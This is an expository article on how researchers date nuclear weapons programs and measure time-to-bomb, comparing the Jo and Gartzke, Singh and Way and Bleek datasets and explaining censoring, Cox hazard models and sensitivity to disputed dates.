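# How researchers date nuclear weapons programs and estimate the time needed to build a bomb

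## What is being timed, and the statistics used to time it

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States tested the first such weapon in July 1945. Nine other states have built their own since, and several more tried but gave up. Since at least Stephen Meyer's 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, political scientists have treated these efforts as data to learn what makes a state more likely to get the bomb and how long the work takes. The political scientist Hymans observes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that policymakers ask intelligence analysts much the same questions. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have since used the timelines as a rough guide to how fast a rival might catch up with a leader.

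Timing a nuclear weapons program requires two dates: the year it began and the year it produced a weapon or stopped. Governments keep such programs secret, so both dates involve some guesswork. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) list ambiguous dates as the first of five serious problems in the field, and add that researchers seldom check properly whether their findings still hold with different dates.

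### From first interest to a weapon

Most efforts begin with a committee of physicists, a feasibility study, or perhaps a small reactor, and this early research doesn't commit anyone to building a bomb. It can last a long time. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and colleagues in Paris obtained a patent on a nuclear explosive charge. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, mention the patent but date the French program from December 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France authorized it.

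That political decision separates a program from research that only keeps the option open. The state then produces fissile material, designs and assembles a weapon, and usually tests one. These steps overlap, since designers can work while builders finish the plants, and a state can skip the test. Hymans's later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), counts Israel and Pakistan as having built working weapons without one. Datasets simplify the sequence. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, use three stages, which they call explore, pursue and acquire. Jo and Gartzke use two, having a program and possessing a weapon.

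Getting fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, usually takes longest. A state has to build either an enrichment plant to concentrate uranium-235, or a reactor to make plutonium and a reprocessing plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, says this is slow because the designs are not public, the plants need much trial and error, the cost is high, and other governments try to stop the work. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on one. By Hymans's account, it spent roughly a billion dollars and made no highly enriched uranium.

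*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) reproduces engineering estimates from a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. A state that already held fissile material would need one year to make a bomb, a state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant four years, and a state starting from scratch six or more. By these estimates, all the work other than obtaining the material takes one year. Actual plants have often taken longer. Sagan also tabulates a 2005 study by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which found that reaching significant production took an average of 14 years with gas centrifuges and 10 years with reprocessing. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuges, seven achieved successful production. Sagan distrusts both sets of numbers as forecasts because Wohlstetter's team generalized from American experience and the laboratory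 averaged advanced industrial states together with much poorer ones.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

*Time-to-bomb* is the number of years from the start of a program to the first nuclear test or first usable weapon. For Britain, which tested its first weapon in October 1952, the figure depends heavily on the start date chosen. Hymans, following Singh and Way's dates, starts the British program in 1946, giving six years. Jo and Gartzke start it in October 1941, with the wartime project that later joined the American one, giving eleven.

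*Catch-up lag* is the number of years between the leader's first weapon and a follower's. For Britain it is seven, from 1945 to 1952, and no argument about the 1940s changes that. The price of this stability is that the lag includes years in which the follower may not have been trying. India's 1974 test came 29 years after the American one, but only ten years after the start of the Indian project, as Hymans dates it. A little arithmetic ties the two quantities together:

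catch-up lag = (follower's start − leader's start) + (follower's time-to-bomb − leader's time-to-bomb)

If the American program is dated from 1942 to 1945, India's 29-year lag behind the United States consists of a start 22 years later and a program seven years longer. Britain's seven-year lag can imply quite different speeds, depending on the start date used. On Hymans's dates, Britain started four years later than the United States and took three years longer. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, it started a year earlier and took eight years longer.

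Sagan defines *nuclear latency* as how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could develop one, from its present level of technology, if it chose to. He distinguishes it from self-sufficiency, the ability to complete every step eventually without outside help, which he thinks no nuclear state has ever shown. Because the decision to build is hypothetical, latency estimates depend on assumptions, including what kind of weapon the state would want. Outside observers often give Japan six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years because it assumed a miniaturized warhead that would fit on a missile, along with new facilities to supply it. Some analysts also account for motive. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, which proposes a new assessment method, defines the term as an expected time to a deliverable weapon that takes the state's intentions into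 account.

*Breakout time* is narrower still. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" to mean a state with existing plants producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. The milestone is a quantity of uranium gas. The state would still have to build the bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, points out. Even so, the figure depends on judgments about how many centrifuges would break, how much material would be wasted and how fast new machines could be installed, according to the association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

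In Iran's case, breakout time and the time to a weapon came to differ widely. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, and US intelligence estimated that the remaining steps would also take a year. Since Iran could do both at once, the total was about one year. By May 2025, shortly before Israeli and American air strikes, the estimate for material had dropped to probably less than a week, while the last detailed public estimate for the other steps, from 2022, was still about a year. So the rule that material takes longest holds for states without plants and stocks, but the other steps can take longer for a state that has them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability, partly because the calculation assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, whereas American officials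 long thought it more likely to use secret ones.

The historical datasets record program dates, from which researchers can calculate time-to-bomb and catch-up lag. They contain no observed latency or breakout times, because nobody can observe how long a state would have taken.

### Country-years and unfinished programs

Most of the studies use country-year data, in which each row describes one country in one year. One column records whether the country acquired a weapon that year, and others record its income, industry, alliances and rivalries. Because each year has its own row, the data can show how these characteristics change. Kroenig's main models use 5,901 rows, covering 156 countries from 1945 to 2000.

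Many programs have no time-to-bomb to record. Jo and Gartzke date the end of South Korea's program to 1975, without a weapon, and Iran's outcome is still open. Statisticians call such cases censored, because a researcher knows only that the program had not succeeded after a certain number of years. Leaving them out and averaging only the successes can mislead, as an invented example shows. The example has eight programs, four in each of two groups of countries.

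| | Years to a bomb | Years until abandoned, no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6, 8 | 20, 20 |
| Group B | 6, 8, 14, 16 | none |

Group A looks faster than group B only when its two abandoned programs are left out. Its successful programs took seven years on average, compared with eleven for group B. Had the abandoned programs succeeded, each would have taken more than 20 years, raising group A's average above (6 + 8 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 13.5. Group B also produced more bombs per year of work, with four in 44 program-years compared with group A's two in 54, a rate about two and a half times as high.

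Methods that handle censoring include abandoned programs in the calculation only for as long as they ran. They assume that a program that stopped had the same prospects at that moment as the programs that continued. But leaders may well cancel a program because it is going badly, in which case the estimated chance of success is too high. One remedy is to model abandonment as a separate outcome. In work summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, Mattiacci and Jones use a model with separate transitions for pursuing, acquiring and reversing course. They find that latency makes all three more likely, which a study of acquisition alone would not show.

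### The Cox model

The usual tool for country-year data with censoring is the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard, h(t), is the chance of acquiring a weapon in a given year, given none so far. The model is

h(t) = h0(t)·exp(βx)

Here h0(t) is a baseline hazard that all the countries share, and it can vary over time in any pattern. The variable x is a characteristic of the country, for instance 1 if it has heavy industry and 0 if not, and β is the number to estimate. With several characteristics, the exponent becomes β1x1 + β2x2 and so on. Moving x from 0 to 1 multiplies the hazard by exp(β), the hazard ratio. A β of 0.7 gives a ratio of about 2, or about twice the chance in any given year, and a β of zero gives a ratio of 1, or no difference.

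To estimate β, the method goes to each date on which some country acquired a weapon and compares that country, i, with every country j that still had none:

exp(βxi) / Σ exp(βxj)

This is the probability, under the model, that the acquirer would be country i rather than one of the others. The estimate is the β that maximizes the product of these fractions. Years in which nobody acquired a weapon add no fraction to the product.

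The model fitted to the eight invented programs gives group B a hazard ratio of about 2.3. This does not mean "2.3 times as fast", because the two quickest programs in each group took exactly the same time and the whole difference arises after year eight. McCaw, Kim and Wei (2022), in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*, point out that a hazard ratio gives more weight to differences that appear late, whereas a difference in median times reflects only the middle of the distribution. *A comparison of different population-level summary measures for randomised trials* explains that the ratio is easy to interpret only if it stays roughly constant over time, which can hardly be tested with a handful of bomb programs.

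A hazard ratio also does not translate directly into years saved. If the hazard is the same every year, doubling it halves the average wait. In bomb programs, however, the hazard rises over time, because no state gets a weapon in the first few months and the chance grows as the plants near completion. If the hazard rises with the square of the time elapsed, doubling it shortens the typical wait by only about a fifth.

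### Why a higher hazard can leave speed unchanged

A larger difficulty comes from the choice of countries. Many studies run the model on all states, including the great majority that never had a program. A state without a program has essentially no chance of building a bomb that year, so for any group of countries

hazard among all states = share of weaponless states with a program × hazard among states with a program

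A characteristic can raise the left-hand side through either factor. Suppose ten of 20 rich countries start a program, two of 20 poor ones do, and every program takes exactly ten years. Five times as many rich countries as poor ones then acquire weapons, and the hazard for rich countries is at least five times as high, even though wealth did not speed up the work. A model of all states also cannot start the clock at the launch of the program, because most of the countries never launched one.

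Kroenig ran his model on all 156 countries and again on only the 18 that had programs, and the difference shows the size of the problem. The hazard ratio for sensitive nuclear assistance, his term for foreign help with weapon design, weapon-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants, was about 8 in the full sample and about 4.4 in the smaller one. The lower figure is the relevant one for a question about speed, though it still describes yearly chances rather than years. Limiting the sample also cut the data from 5,901 country-years to 398.

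### How few cases there are

The thousands of rows make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The number of acquisitions is fairly settled, but the number of programs is less certain. Even the co-publisher's web notice for Bleek's paper gives 16 programs instead of 17. Hymans also counts 17 and describes a "rough consensus" on the number, but Jo and Gartzke list 21 states, including wartime Germany and Japan. A fair working range is 17 to about 20.

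A Cox model's estimate depends on the acquisitions in the data, and Kroenig's period has nine, so his estimate rests on at most nine fractions, however many country-years pass without an acquisition. Three of the nine acquirers had received sensitive assistance. The invented example shows how imprecise an estimate from so few events can be. With six acquisitions, its hazard ratio of 2.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to about 12.5, which ranges from a large disadvantage to a very large advantage. According to an essay published by CSIS, the Washington research institute, recoding a few events, or adding or removing a few cases, can change the substantive findings of these studies.

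Comparisons over time rely on even fewer cases. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts seven acquisitions in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War and one since, so there are only three later countries to compare with the early ones on how long success took.

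## Three datasets and the start dates they assign

There are so few nuclear weapons programs to study that changing a handful of dates can change a study's findings, and most researchers take their dates from someone else's list. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a special issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describe the lists by Singh and Way and by Jo and Gartzke as the field's standard measures, and most contributors to the issue used or improved on them. Forecasters rely on them too. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a model of countries' propensity to proliferate on past years, treating Singh and Way's categories as the "truth" that the model had to match. Bleek later compiled a third list, partly to show where scholars disagree.

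### Authorization or visible activity

Jo and Gartzke date a program from the year a country's highest decision maker authorized it to the year the highest decision maker terminated it. Reasonably reliable dates exist for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The American program starts on January 19, 1942, when President Roosevelt approved a plan to develop the weapon. Roosevelt had set up a Uranium Committee earlier, after a letter from Albert Einstein, but the committee does not count as a program. The Chinese program starts on January 15, 1956, at a meeting that Mao Zedong chaired.

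Other states rarely announce such decisions. For these undeclared states, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which outsiders could see nuclear activity "increase noticeably", though their codebook gives no threshold for "noticeably". They count building or buying reactors, and building plants to mill uranium, enrich it or reprocess spent fuel, but exclude small reactors for basic research.

Jo and Gartzke also date undeclared states' programs from a leader's decision when they have evidence of one. Pakistan's program starts in 1972, when Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a group of scientists and aides at Multan that he intended to develop nuclear weapons. For other states, the evidence is more mixed. They date South Africa's program from 1971, when the Minister of Mines allowed the Atomic Energy Board to investigate nuclear explosives, although Prime Minister John Vorster did not order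 an explosive capability until 1974. They date Iraq's from 1973, when it opened negotiations to buy French reactors, and wartime Germany's from 1941, the year the army's weapons research office issued a patent for a reactor bomb. The French patent of 1939 did not start a program, because France's leaders did not yet know that such a weapon might be possible.

### How visible activity can bias the clock

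Dating a program from visible activity can make it look shorter or longer than it was. Suppose a leader secretly authorizes a bomb in 1970, outsiders notice construction in 1975, and the country has a weapon in 1985. The program took 15 years, but a researcher who counts from the construction will record 10. Suppose instead that the country begins building reactors in 1970 to generate electricity, and its leader decides on a bomb only in 1975. The program took 10 years, but the researcher will record 15. The researcher cannot tell from the construction alone which of these happened.

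Such errors are unlikely to cancel out across countries, because they depend on the type of country. Researchers date a program too late when the state hides its work well, which makes the program look faster than it was, and they may date it too early, making it look slower, when the state has a large civilian nuclear industry.

Because buying a reactor counts as nuclear activity, the purchase can set a program's start date, as it nearly did for Iraq. A study that compares countries with and without foreign suppliers could then find a difference in program length that comes partly from the dating rule.

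Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. The five declared powers had all started by 1956, so every program that Jo and Gartzke date after that year belongs to an undeclared state. Comparing early and late programs therefore partly means comparing programs that have documented decisions with programs that don't. Nobody can predict the direction of the resulting bias, because secrecy makes the assigned start dates of some later programs too late and civilian construction makes others too early.

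### Exploring and pursuing

Singh and Way avoid some of this difficulty by putting early interest in a separate category. Hymans, who builds on their list, explains that states that "pursue" the bomb have decided to launch a dedicated effort to build it, while states that "explore" are keeping the option open. A state "acquires" when it has a weapon. The stages do not overlap, so each country-year belongs to only one.

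*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) prints a March 2011 update of the list beside Jo and Gartzke's dates. In the update, Israel explores nuclear weapons from 1949 to 1957, pursues them from 1958 to 1968 and acquires them in 1969. Israel therefore took 20 years counting from exploration, or 11 counting from pursuit. For North Korea, the figures are 41 and 26 years. Most researchers interested in speed would count from pursuit, because a state that is only exploring has not yet decided to build a bomb.

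Jo and Gartzke's single category does not match either of Singh and Way's stages. Their start dates for Israel (1955) and South Africa (1971) fall in years when Singh and Way have those countries exploring. They start Iran's program in 1974, two years before Singh and Way have it exploring. They also list a Swedish program from 1946 to 1969, where Singh and Way record only 24 years of exploration.

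The March 2011 version of Singh and Way's list has 19 states that pursued or acquired weapons, and Jo and Gartzke's list has 21 states with programs. Both include all ten states that eventually built a bomb, but they agree much less on which states tried and failed. Only six other states are on both: Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan. Singh and Way add Australia, Egypt and Libya. Jo and Gartzke add Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania, along with wartime Germany and Japan, whose efforts ended in the year Singh and Way's list begins.

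Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt, saying that its ambitions never became an actual program because it failed to acquire the large reactors needed to make plutonium. But failing to get a reactor is one way a program can fail. If researchers exclude efforts that went badly early on, the remaining programs will look more successful than attempts to build the bomb really were. Australia is different because its work in the 1950s was part of a joint project that Britain led.

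### Bleek's alternative dates

Bleek wrote his 2017 paper to help researchers agree on the timing of proliferation, or at least identify where and why they disagree. For each country, he explains and documents the dates he assigns to the start of its nuclear weapons activity and, if it stopped, the end. He also lists other plausible dates and notes where his own differ from those of other scholars.

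With a list of plausible alternative dates, a researcher can test whether a finding depends on the dates by changing only those that historians dispute. This is more informative than shifting every date by a year or two, because the uncertainty varies from country to country. The year of the first Soviet test is not in doubt, while the start of the Israeli program could move by almost a decade.

Readers outside political science are most likely to meet this work through Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), a yearly series built on it. The series has three positions besides having no interest:

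- *Considering*: leaders explore whether acquiring weapons is possible and desirable, or the country expands its capabilities without a dedicated program.
- *Pursuing*: the country has an active program to acquire weapons, or to become able to build them at short notice.
- *Possessing*: the country has a nuclear explosive device that it can deliver.

Our World in Data's wording about short notice makes its definition of pursuit broader than Hymans's. It would count a government as pursuing weapons if it launched a dedicated program to get within a few months of a bomb but never decided to finish one, whereas Hymans might well describe that government as hedging. A program meant to stop short of a bomb has no time-to-bomb, and treating it as an unfinished attempt would understate how quickly states succeed when they try.

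Our World in Data leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory. But Jo and Gartzke mention that Ariel Levite, who studied states that gave up nuclear weapons, lists all three as having attained them. The three countries inherited the weapons, so they add nothing to the evidence on how quickly a state can build one.

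### Dates for nine countries

The table gives the two standard lists for nine countries. A single year marks the start of a stage, and a range marks an effort that stopped. Jo and Gartzke's dates come from their 2006 codebook, and Singh and Way's come from the March 2011 update.

| | Jo and Gartzke: program | Jo and Gartzke: possession | Singh and Way: explore | Singh and Way: pursue | Singh and Way: acquire |
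|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1949 | – | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | 1941 | 1952 | 1945 | 1947 | 1952 |
| Israel | 1955 | 1966 | 1949 | 1958 | 1969 |
| India | 1964–65, 1972 | 1988 | 1954 | 1964 | 1988 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 1969 | 1974 | 1979 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1987 | – | 1972 | 1987 |
| North Korea | 1982 | – | 1965 | 1980 | 2006 |
| Iran | 1974–78, 1984 | – | 1976 | 1985 | – |
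| Yugoslavia | 1953–63, 1982–87 | – | 1954–65, 1974–88 | – | – |

Six of these countries have an acquisition date on both lists, and the dates differ only for Israel. The start dates match only for Pakistan and, if one ignores the interruption, for India. Most of the disagreement about time-to-bomb therefore comes from the start dates. Depending on the list, the Soviet program took six years or four, the South African program eight or five, and the British program 11 or five. Israel's took 11 years on both lists, but only because Singh and Way date both the start and the acquisition three years later than the other list does.

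The Soviet and British start dates depend on how much a wartime project counts. Jo and Gartzke date the Soviet program to February 1943, when the State Defense Committee resolved to begin one. The March 2011 list gives 1945, but it covers no earlier years. Ecdat's *Nations with nuclear weapons*, a small dataset for users of the statistical language R, also gives 1945, on the grounds that Soviet work got little official attention before Hiroshima and that Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge 16 days after the bombing. Ecdat dates the British program to January 8, 1947, when the government decided on a program of its own after the United States had refused to share much of the wartime work.

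Either choice is defensible. Counting from 1943 gives the length of the whole effort, including two years when the Soviet project had been approved but had few resources. Counting from 1945 gives the time a superpower needed once it made the bomb a priority. A researcher who uses the later date for the Soviet Union should also date other countries' programs from when serious spending began, but few countries have a reliable date for that.

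Ecdat also illustrates a different approach, dating a program from the event that made leaders want a bomb. It dates Israel's program from March 1949, at the end of the first Arab–Israeli war, and India's from November 1962, when India lost a war with China. It dates Pakistan's from January 1972, a few weeks after the defeat that cost the country more than half its population. Pakistan's decision to build a bomb came at nearly the same time as the motive, but Israel's may have come six to nine years later. Starting from the motive therefore adds years to the measured length of some programs and almost nothing to others.

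### India's two authorizations

India has two candidate start dates and two candidate end dates. In late 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorized a project to develop an underground nuclear explosive, which he wanted to keep peaceful. He died in January 1966, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, canceled the project that year. From 1967 to 1971 a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Center kept developing nuclear explosives without official approval. Gandhi authorized a new project in 1972, and India exploded a device in 1974.

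India then held back. Jo and Gartzke judge that it possessed weapons only from 1988, when it had components that it could assemble quickly and disperse to an air base. Singh and Way also use 1988. Depending on the dates, India's time-to-bomb is anything from two years to 24:

| | To the 1974 test | To usable weapons in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1964 authorization | 10 years | 24 years |
| From the 1972 authorization | 2 years | 16 years |

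The two-year figure is the least informative. It leaves out the work of the 1960s and all the scientists' unauthorized work, so it doesn't show that India went from nothing to an explosion in two years. The 24-year figure is too long because it includes the years after 1974 when India could have built weapons but chose not to. The ten years from 1964 to 1974, which Hymans uses, are probably the best measure of technical speed, though he points out that the project in those years aimed at a "peaceful nuclear explosive" rather than a weapon.

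The datasets also treat the gap between the authorizations differently. Jo and Gartzke stop the Indian program at the end of 1965 and restart it in 1972, because their rule requires the approval of the highest decision maker. Singh and Way have India pursuing weapons continuously from 1964. In country-year data, Singh and Way's coding therefore gives India six more years of unsuccessful effort.

### North Korea and Iran: dating from activity

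Jo and Gartzke say they do not know when North Korea decided to build a bomb. They think a concerted effort probably began between 1980 and 1982, and they chose 1982 because that was when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon, the site of the country's main nuclear complex. Their start date is therefore the year a foreign agency noticed the program.

According to Ecdat, North Korea reportedly asked the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons in 1963 and China in 1964 and 1974, and both refused. Around 1980 it began mining its own uranium and building a plant to process the ore. Ecdat dates the start of the program to January 1980 "for lack of something better". Using 1982 instead would matter little, because the program lasted more than 20 years on either date. A start date in the 1960s would make it much longer, but whether that date is right depends on whether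 a state that asks for help and is refused has a program.

North Korea also formally renounced its program in a 1994 agreement with the United States. Jo and Gartzke still count the following years as program years because North Korea kept up a substantial effort that used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. A researcher who treated the plutonium effort as suspended during that time would count fewer years of active work.

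Jo and Gartzke use activity to date both the start and the restart of Iran's program. They put the start in 1974, when the Shah's government established the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran and signed a ten-year contract for nuclear fuel with the United States. The 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq interrupted the work. Jo and Gartzke put the restart in 1984, citing an isotope separation facility that Iran had reopened in 1983, a new research center at Isfahan and the purchase of a reactor from China in 1985.

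None of this is evidence of a decision to build a bomb, and a government that wanted nuclear electricity would also take the steps of 1974. Singh and Way are more cautious about the 1970s. They date Iran's exploration of nuclear weapons from 1976 and its pursuit of them from 1985. By 2002, Iran had 24 program-years on Jo and Gartzke's dates and 18 on Singh and Way's. All of these count as years of trying without success, so mistaking civilian activity for the start of a weapons program lowers the estimated chance of success for any group of countries that includes Iran.

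### Yugoslavia and Argentina: was there a program?

Jo and Gartzke's codebook gives two start dates for Yugoslavia's first nuclear weapons effort. The entry's heading gives 1948 to 1963, but the text beneath it and the summary table give 1953 as the start. Jo and Gartzke mention an allegation that President Tito decided to seek nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, but they choose 1953 because an official document listed the production of atomic weapons as one of two goals of the nuclear program. The intended date is therefore 1953, and a researcher who copied the heading would add five years in which the effort failed to produce a bomb. The second Yugoslav effort starts in 1982, with a dedicated project called Program A, and ends in July 1987.

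Singh and Way code Yugoslavia as only exploring nuclear weapons, from 1954 to 1965 and again from 1974 to 1988. Hymans argues that the later period clearly meets their standard for pursuit, because Tito directly ordered a nuclear weapons project in 1974. He suspects that they downgraded the effort because it never amounted to anything. If he is right, this is the same mistake as leaving out Egypt. Coders should assign a stage based on what a country's leaders decided and did, because taking the result into account removes failures from the data.

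Hymans disagrees with two of the datasets about Argentina. Singh and Way date its pursuit of weapons from 1978 to 1990, and Jo and Gartzke date its program from 1976 to 1990. The codebook's evidence is that the military government put a navy captain in charge of the atomic energy commission in 1976, decided in 1978 to build a reprocessing plant, and secretly began an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Jo and Gartzke chose 1976 partly because decisions usually take at least a fiscal year to carry out. President Raúl Alfonsín cut the commission's budget by 40 percent in 1984, and the effort ended with a joint declaration with Brazil in 1990.

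In a detailed study first published in 2001, Hymans concluded that Argentina never had a nuclear weapons project. Nobody disputes that Argentina built plants that could have served one, but researchers cannot tell from visible activity what the government wanted them for. Depending on how they judge its intent, Argentina adds either more than a decade of failure to a dataset or nothing.

### When a program has succeeded

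Researchers dispute the end dates in the standard lists less than the start dates, but they still have to choose what counts as success. Hymans uses the first successful nuclear test, or the introduction of operational weapons in the rare cases where a state skipped the test. Jo and Gartzke apply a looser standard to undeclared states. They date Israel's possession from 1966, when it was ready to assemble the necessary components, and Pakistan's from 1987, when the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan strongly hinted that his country had the capability.

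These choices produce dates for Israel's bomb that range from 1966 to 1979. The components were ready in 1966. Jo and Gartzke cite interviews with key figures in the program by the historian Avner Cohen, who puts the first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969. Singh and Way use 1969, and the program length that Hymans gives implies about 1973. Ecdat, which requires a test date for every country, uses the Vela incident of 1979, a flash over the southern ocean that may have been an Israeli test. The 1979 date is a poor measure of speed because Israel had been able to assemble a weapon long before then.

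Outsiders can usually detect a nuclear test, but how long a country waits to test a weapon it already has depends on politics. Pakistan tested in 1998, 11 years after Khan's hint. Using the test as the end date would lengthen the program from 15 years to 26, even though Pakistan's engineers worked at the same speed. A test can also fail. The March 2011 list uses North Korea's first test, in October 2006, as its acquisition date. Hymans considers that test unsuccessful and uses 2009, which lengthens the program from 26 years to 29.

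Jo and Gartzke also treat similar events differently. They count China's first test, in 1964, as the start of possession, but not India's, in 1974, because India built no weapons afterward. That is reasonable in a study of which states have arsenals, but in a study of speed it means that China's development time ends at its first explosion while India's continues for another 14 years. Our World in Data at least applies the same rule to every country. It requires a deliverable device, which makes a test "neither sufficient nor necessary", though it is harder to establish when a secret device became deliverable than when an explosion took place.

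The end dates of failed programs get less attention than start dates and can differ by more. Jo and Gartzke have Iraq trying from 1973 to 2002, or 29 years. Singh and Way date its pursuit from 1982 to 1995, or 13 years, and Hymans counts nine years. Adding or removing up to 20 years of Iraqi failure can noticeably change the estimated chance of success for countries that resemble Iraq.

### Versions and later revisions

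Two researchers can cite the same list and still use different dates. Singh and Way revised their dates after their 2004 article as new information came out. Way and Weeks report that the main change was to Egypt, which the updated version lists as pursuing weapons from 1965 to 1974, and that Iraq, Libya and North Korea got new end dates. Hymans also used Singh and Way's list, and the changes he reports are removing Argentina, upgrading Yugoslavia, adding Syria and moving North Korea's success to 2009. But his list also lacks Australia, Egypt and Taiwan, which the March 2011 version includes, and starts Britain in 1946 instead of 1947, so he presumably worked from another version.

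Dates also change when researchers copy them. Way and Weeks reprint Jo and Gartzke's dates with the Soviet program starting in 1945 instead of 1943, the British in 1946 instead of 1941 and the South Korean in 1972 instead of 1971. They combine India's two efforts into one, do the same for Iran, and omit Argentina. Some of these changes make sense because their analysis starts in 1946, so they didn't need wartime dates. But the changed dates would badly distort a calculation of time-to-bomb, cutting the British figure from 11 years to six. Jo and Gartzke's codebook is the better source for their dates.

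Our World in Data extended Bleek's list to 2023 in a version published in January 2024, checking recent years against information from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organization. Our World in Data's *Number of countries pursuing nuclear weapons* (2024), a count drawn from the same material, still ended in 2023 when its record was last updated, in August 2026. For earlier decades, both series use dates that the staff extracted by hand from Bleek's 2017 paper. They therefore do not reflect the 2025 strikes on Iran or any historical evidence that has changed what is known about older programs since Bleek wrote.

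### Testing findings on other dates

Disputed dates would matter less if researchers routinely repeated their analyses with different ones. Montgomery and Sagan complained in 2009 that researchers rarely did this, and that they often chose datasets and methods for convenience instead of fitting them to the question. They used the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to illustrate the danger of relying on stock datasets. A list made to explain which states seek weapons may be poorly suited to measuring how long the work takes, because a date that is three years off can greatly change the measured time but hardly affects the explanation.

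Way and Weeks tested whether personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the whole state, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They thought reasonable analysts could disagree about what counts as a program, so they ran every analysis on both standard lists of dates. On Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes were pursuing weapons in 7 percent of their years and other regimes in 2.1 percent, a ratio of more than three. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent, a ratio of two.

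Their Cox models show a subtler effect. In the model that controls for economic development, the hazard ratio for personalist regimes was nearly the same on both sets of dates, 3.02 with Singh and Way's and 3.12 with Jo and Gartzke's. But the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if regime type had no effect, was 0.024 with Singh and Way's dates and 0.062 with Jo and Gartzke's. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so whether a team using only one list reported a significant effect would have depended on which list it chose. The direction of the finding holds on both lists, but it deserves less confidence than Singh and Way's dates alone suggest.

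Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) also reran its results, using Bleek's dates. Miller collected about 200 American intelligence assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if analysts put the odds above 50 percent and the event happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if they put the odds below 50 percent and it did not happen. Close to 80 percent of the assessments were correct, and accuracy improved sharply after the late 1950s.

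The main results used Singh and Way's dates for pursuit. In the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, Miller substitutes Bleek's, and the pattern survives:

| Share of assessments correct | All years | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way's dates | 78% | 49% | 87% |
| Bleek's dates | 75% | 49% | 83% |

Changing the dates lowers the analysts' overall accuracy by about three percentage points and barely affects the improvement. Jo and Gartzke's list might have been a harder test. Sweden was the subject of 13 of the 199 assessments, and Singh and Way list it as only exploring nuclear weapons in those years, while Jo and Gartzke list it as having a program throughout. Using Jo and Gartzke's list would probably change the right answer for many of the 13.

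The answer to Miller's question also depends little on the exact start date. When a forecast covers ten years, moving a program's start by two or three years seldom turns a correct assessment into a wrong one. But the same change can greatly alter a measure of the program's speed. For example, moving South Africa's start from 1974 to 1971 makes its program 60 percent longer.

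## Singh and Way, Jo and Gartzke: does industrial capacity bring the bomb sooner?

Once researchers have dates for nuclear weapons programs, they can check whether the successful countries had industrial capacity in common. A program needs metal, acids, electricity and skilled engineers, and a country that makes steel and cars already has some of these. Industry could make a government more likely to start a program, or it could help the program finish sooner, and most published estimates mix these two effects.

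### Counting the countries that could build a bomb

Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, wanted to test the "technological imperative", the idea that a country able to build nuclear weapons will sooner or later do so. To identify the able countries, Meyer chose ten indicators of the resources for a simple weapons program and used stand-ins for those that nobody could measure directly. Meyer counted a country as having nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and as having specialists in explosives and electronics if it made cars, or if it assembled cars and made radios and televisions. According to Sagan, 34 states qualified in 1982.

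By Singh and Way's dates, only seven states had nuclear weapons that year. Meyer concluded that political and military motives explained past decisions better than technical ability did, and combined those motives into a yearly "nuclear propensity" between 0 and 1. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011) reproduces his result for Pakistan, whose propensity rises sharply from about 1970, two years before its program began.

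Richard Stoll later extended Meyer's data and counted 48 capable states in 1992, up from 34 ten years earlier. Part of the increase may come from a looser rule on uranium. Meyer required a country to have its own deposits, whereas Stoll assumed that every country could buy uranium. A country that had failed Meyer's test only for lack of uranium would therefore pass Stoll's without having changed. For this reason, the two totals cannot be used to measure how far the ability to build a bomb spread in those ten years.

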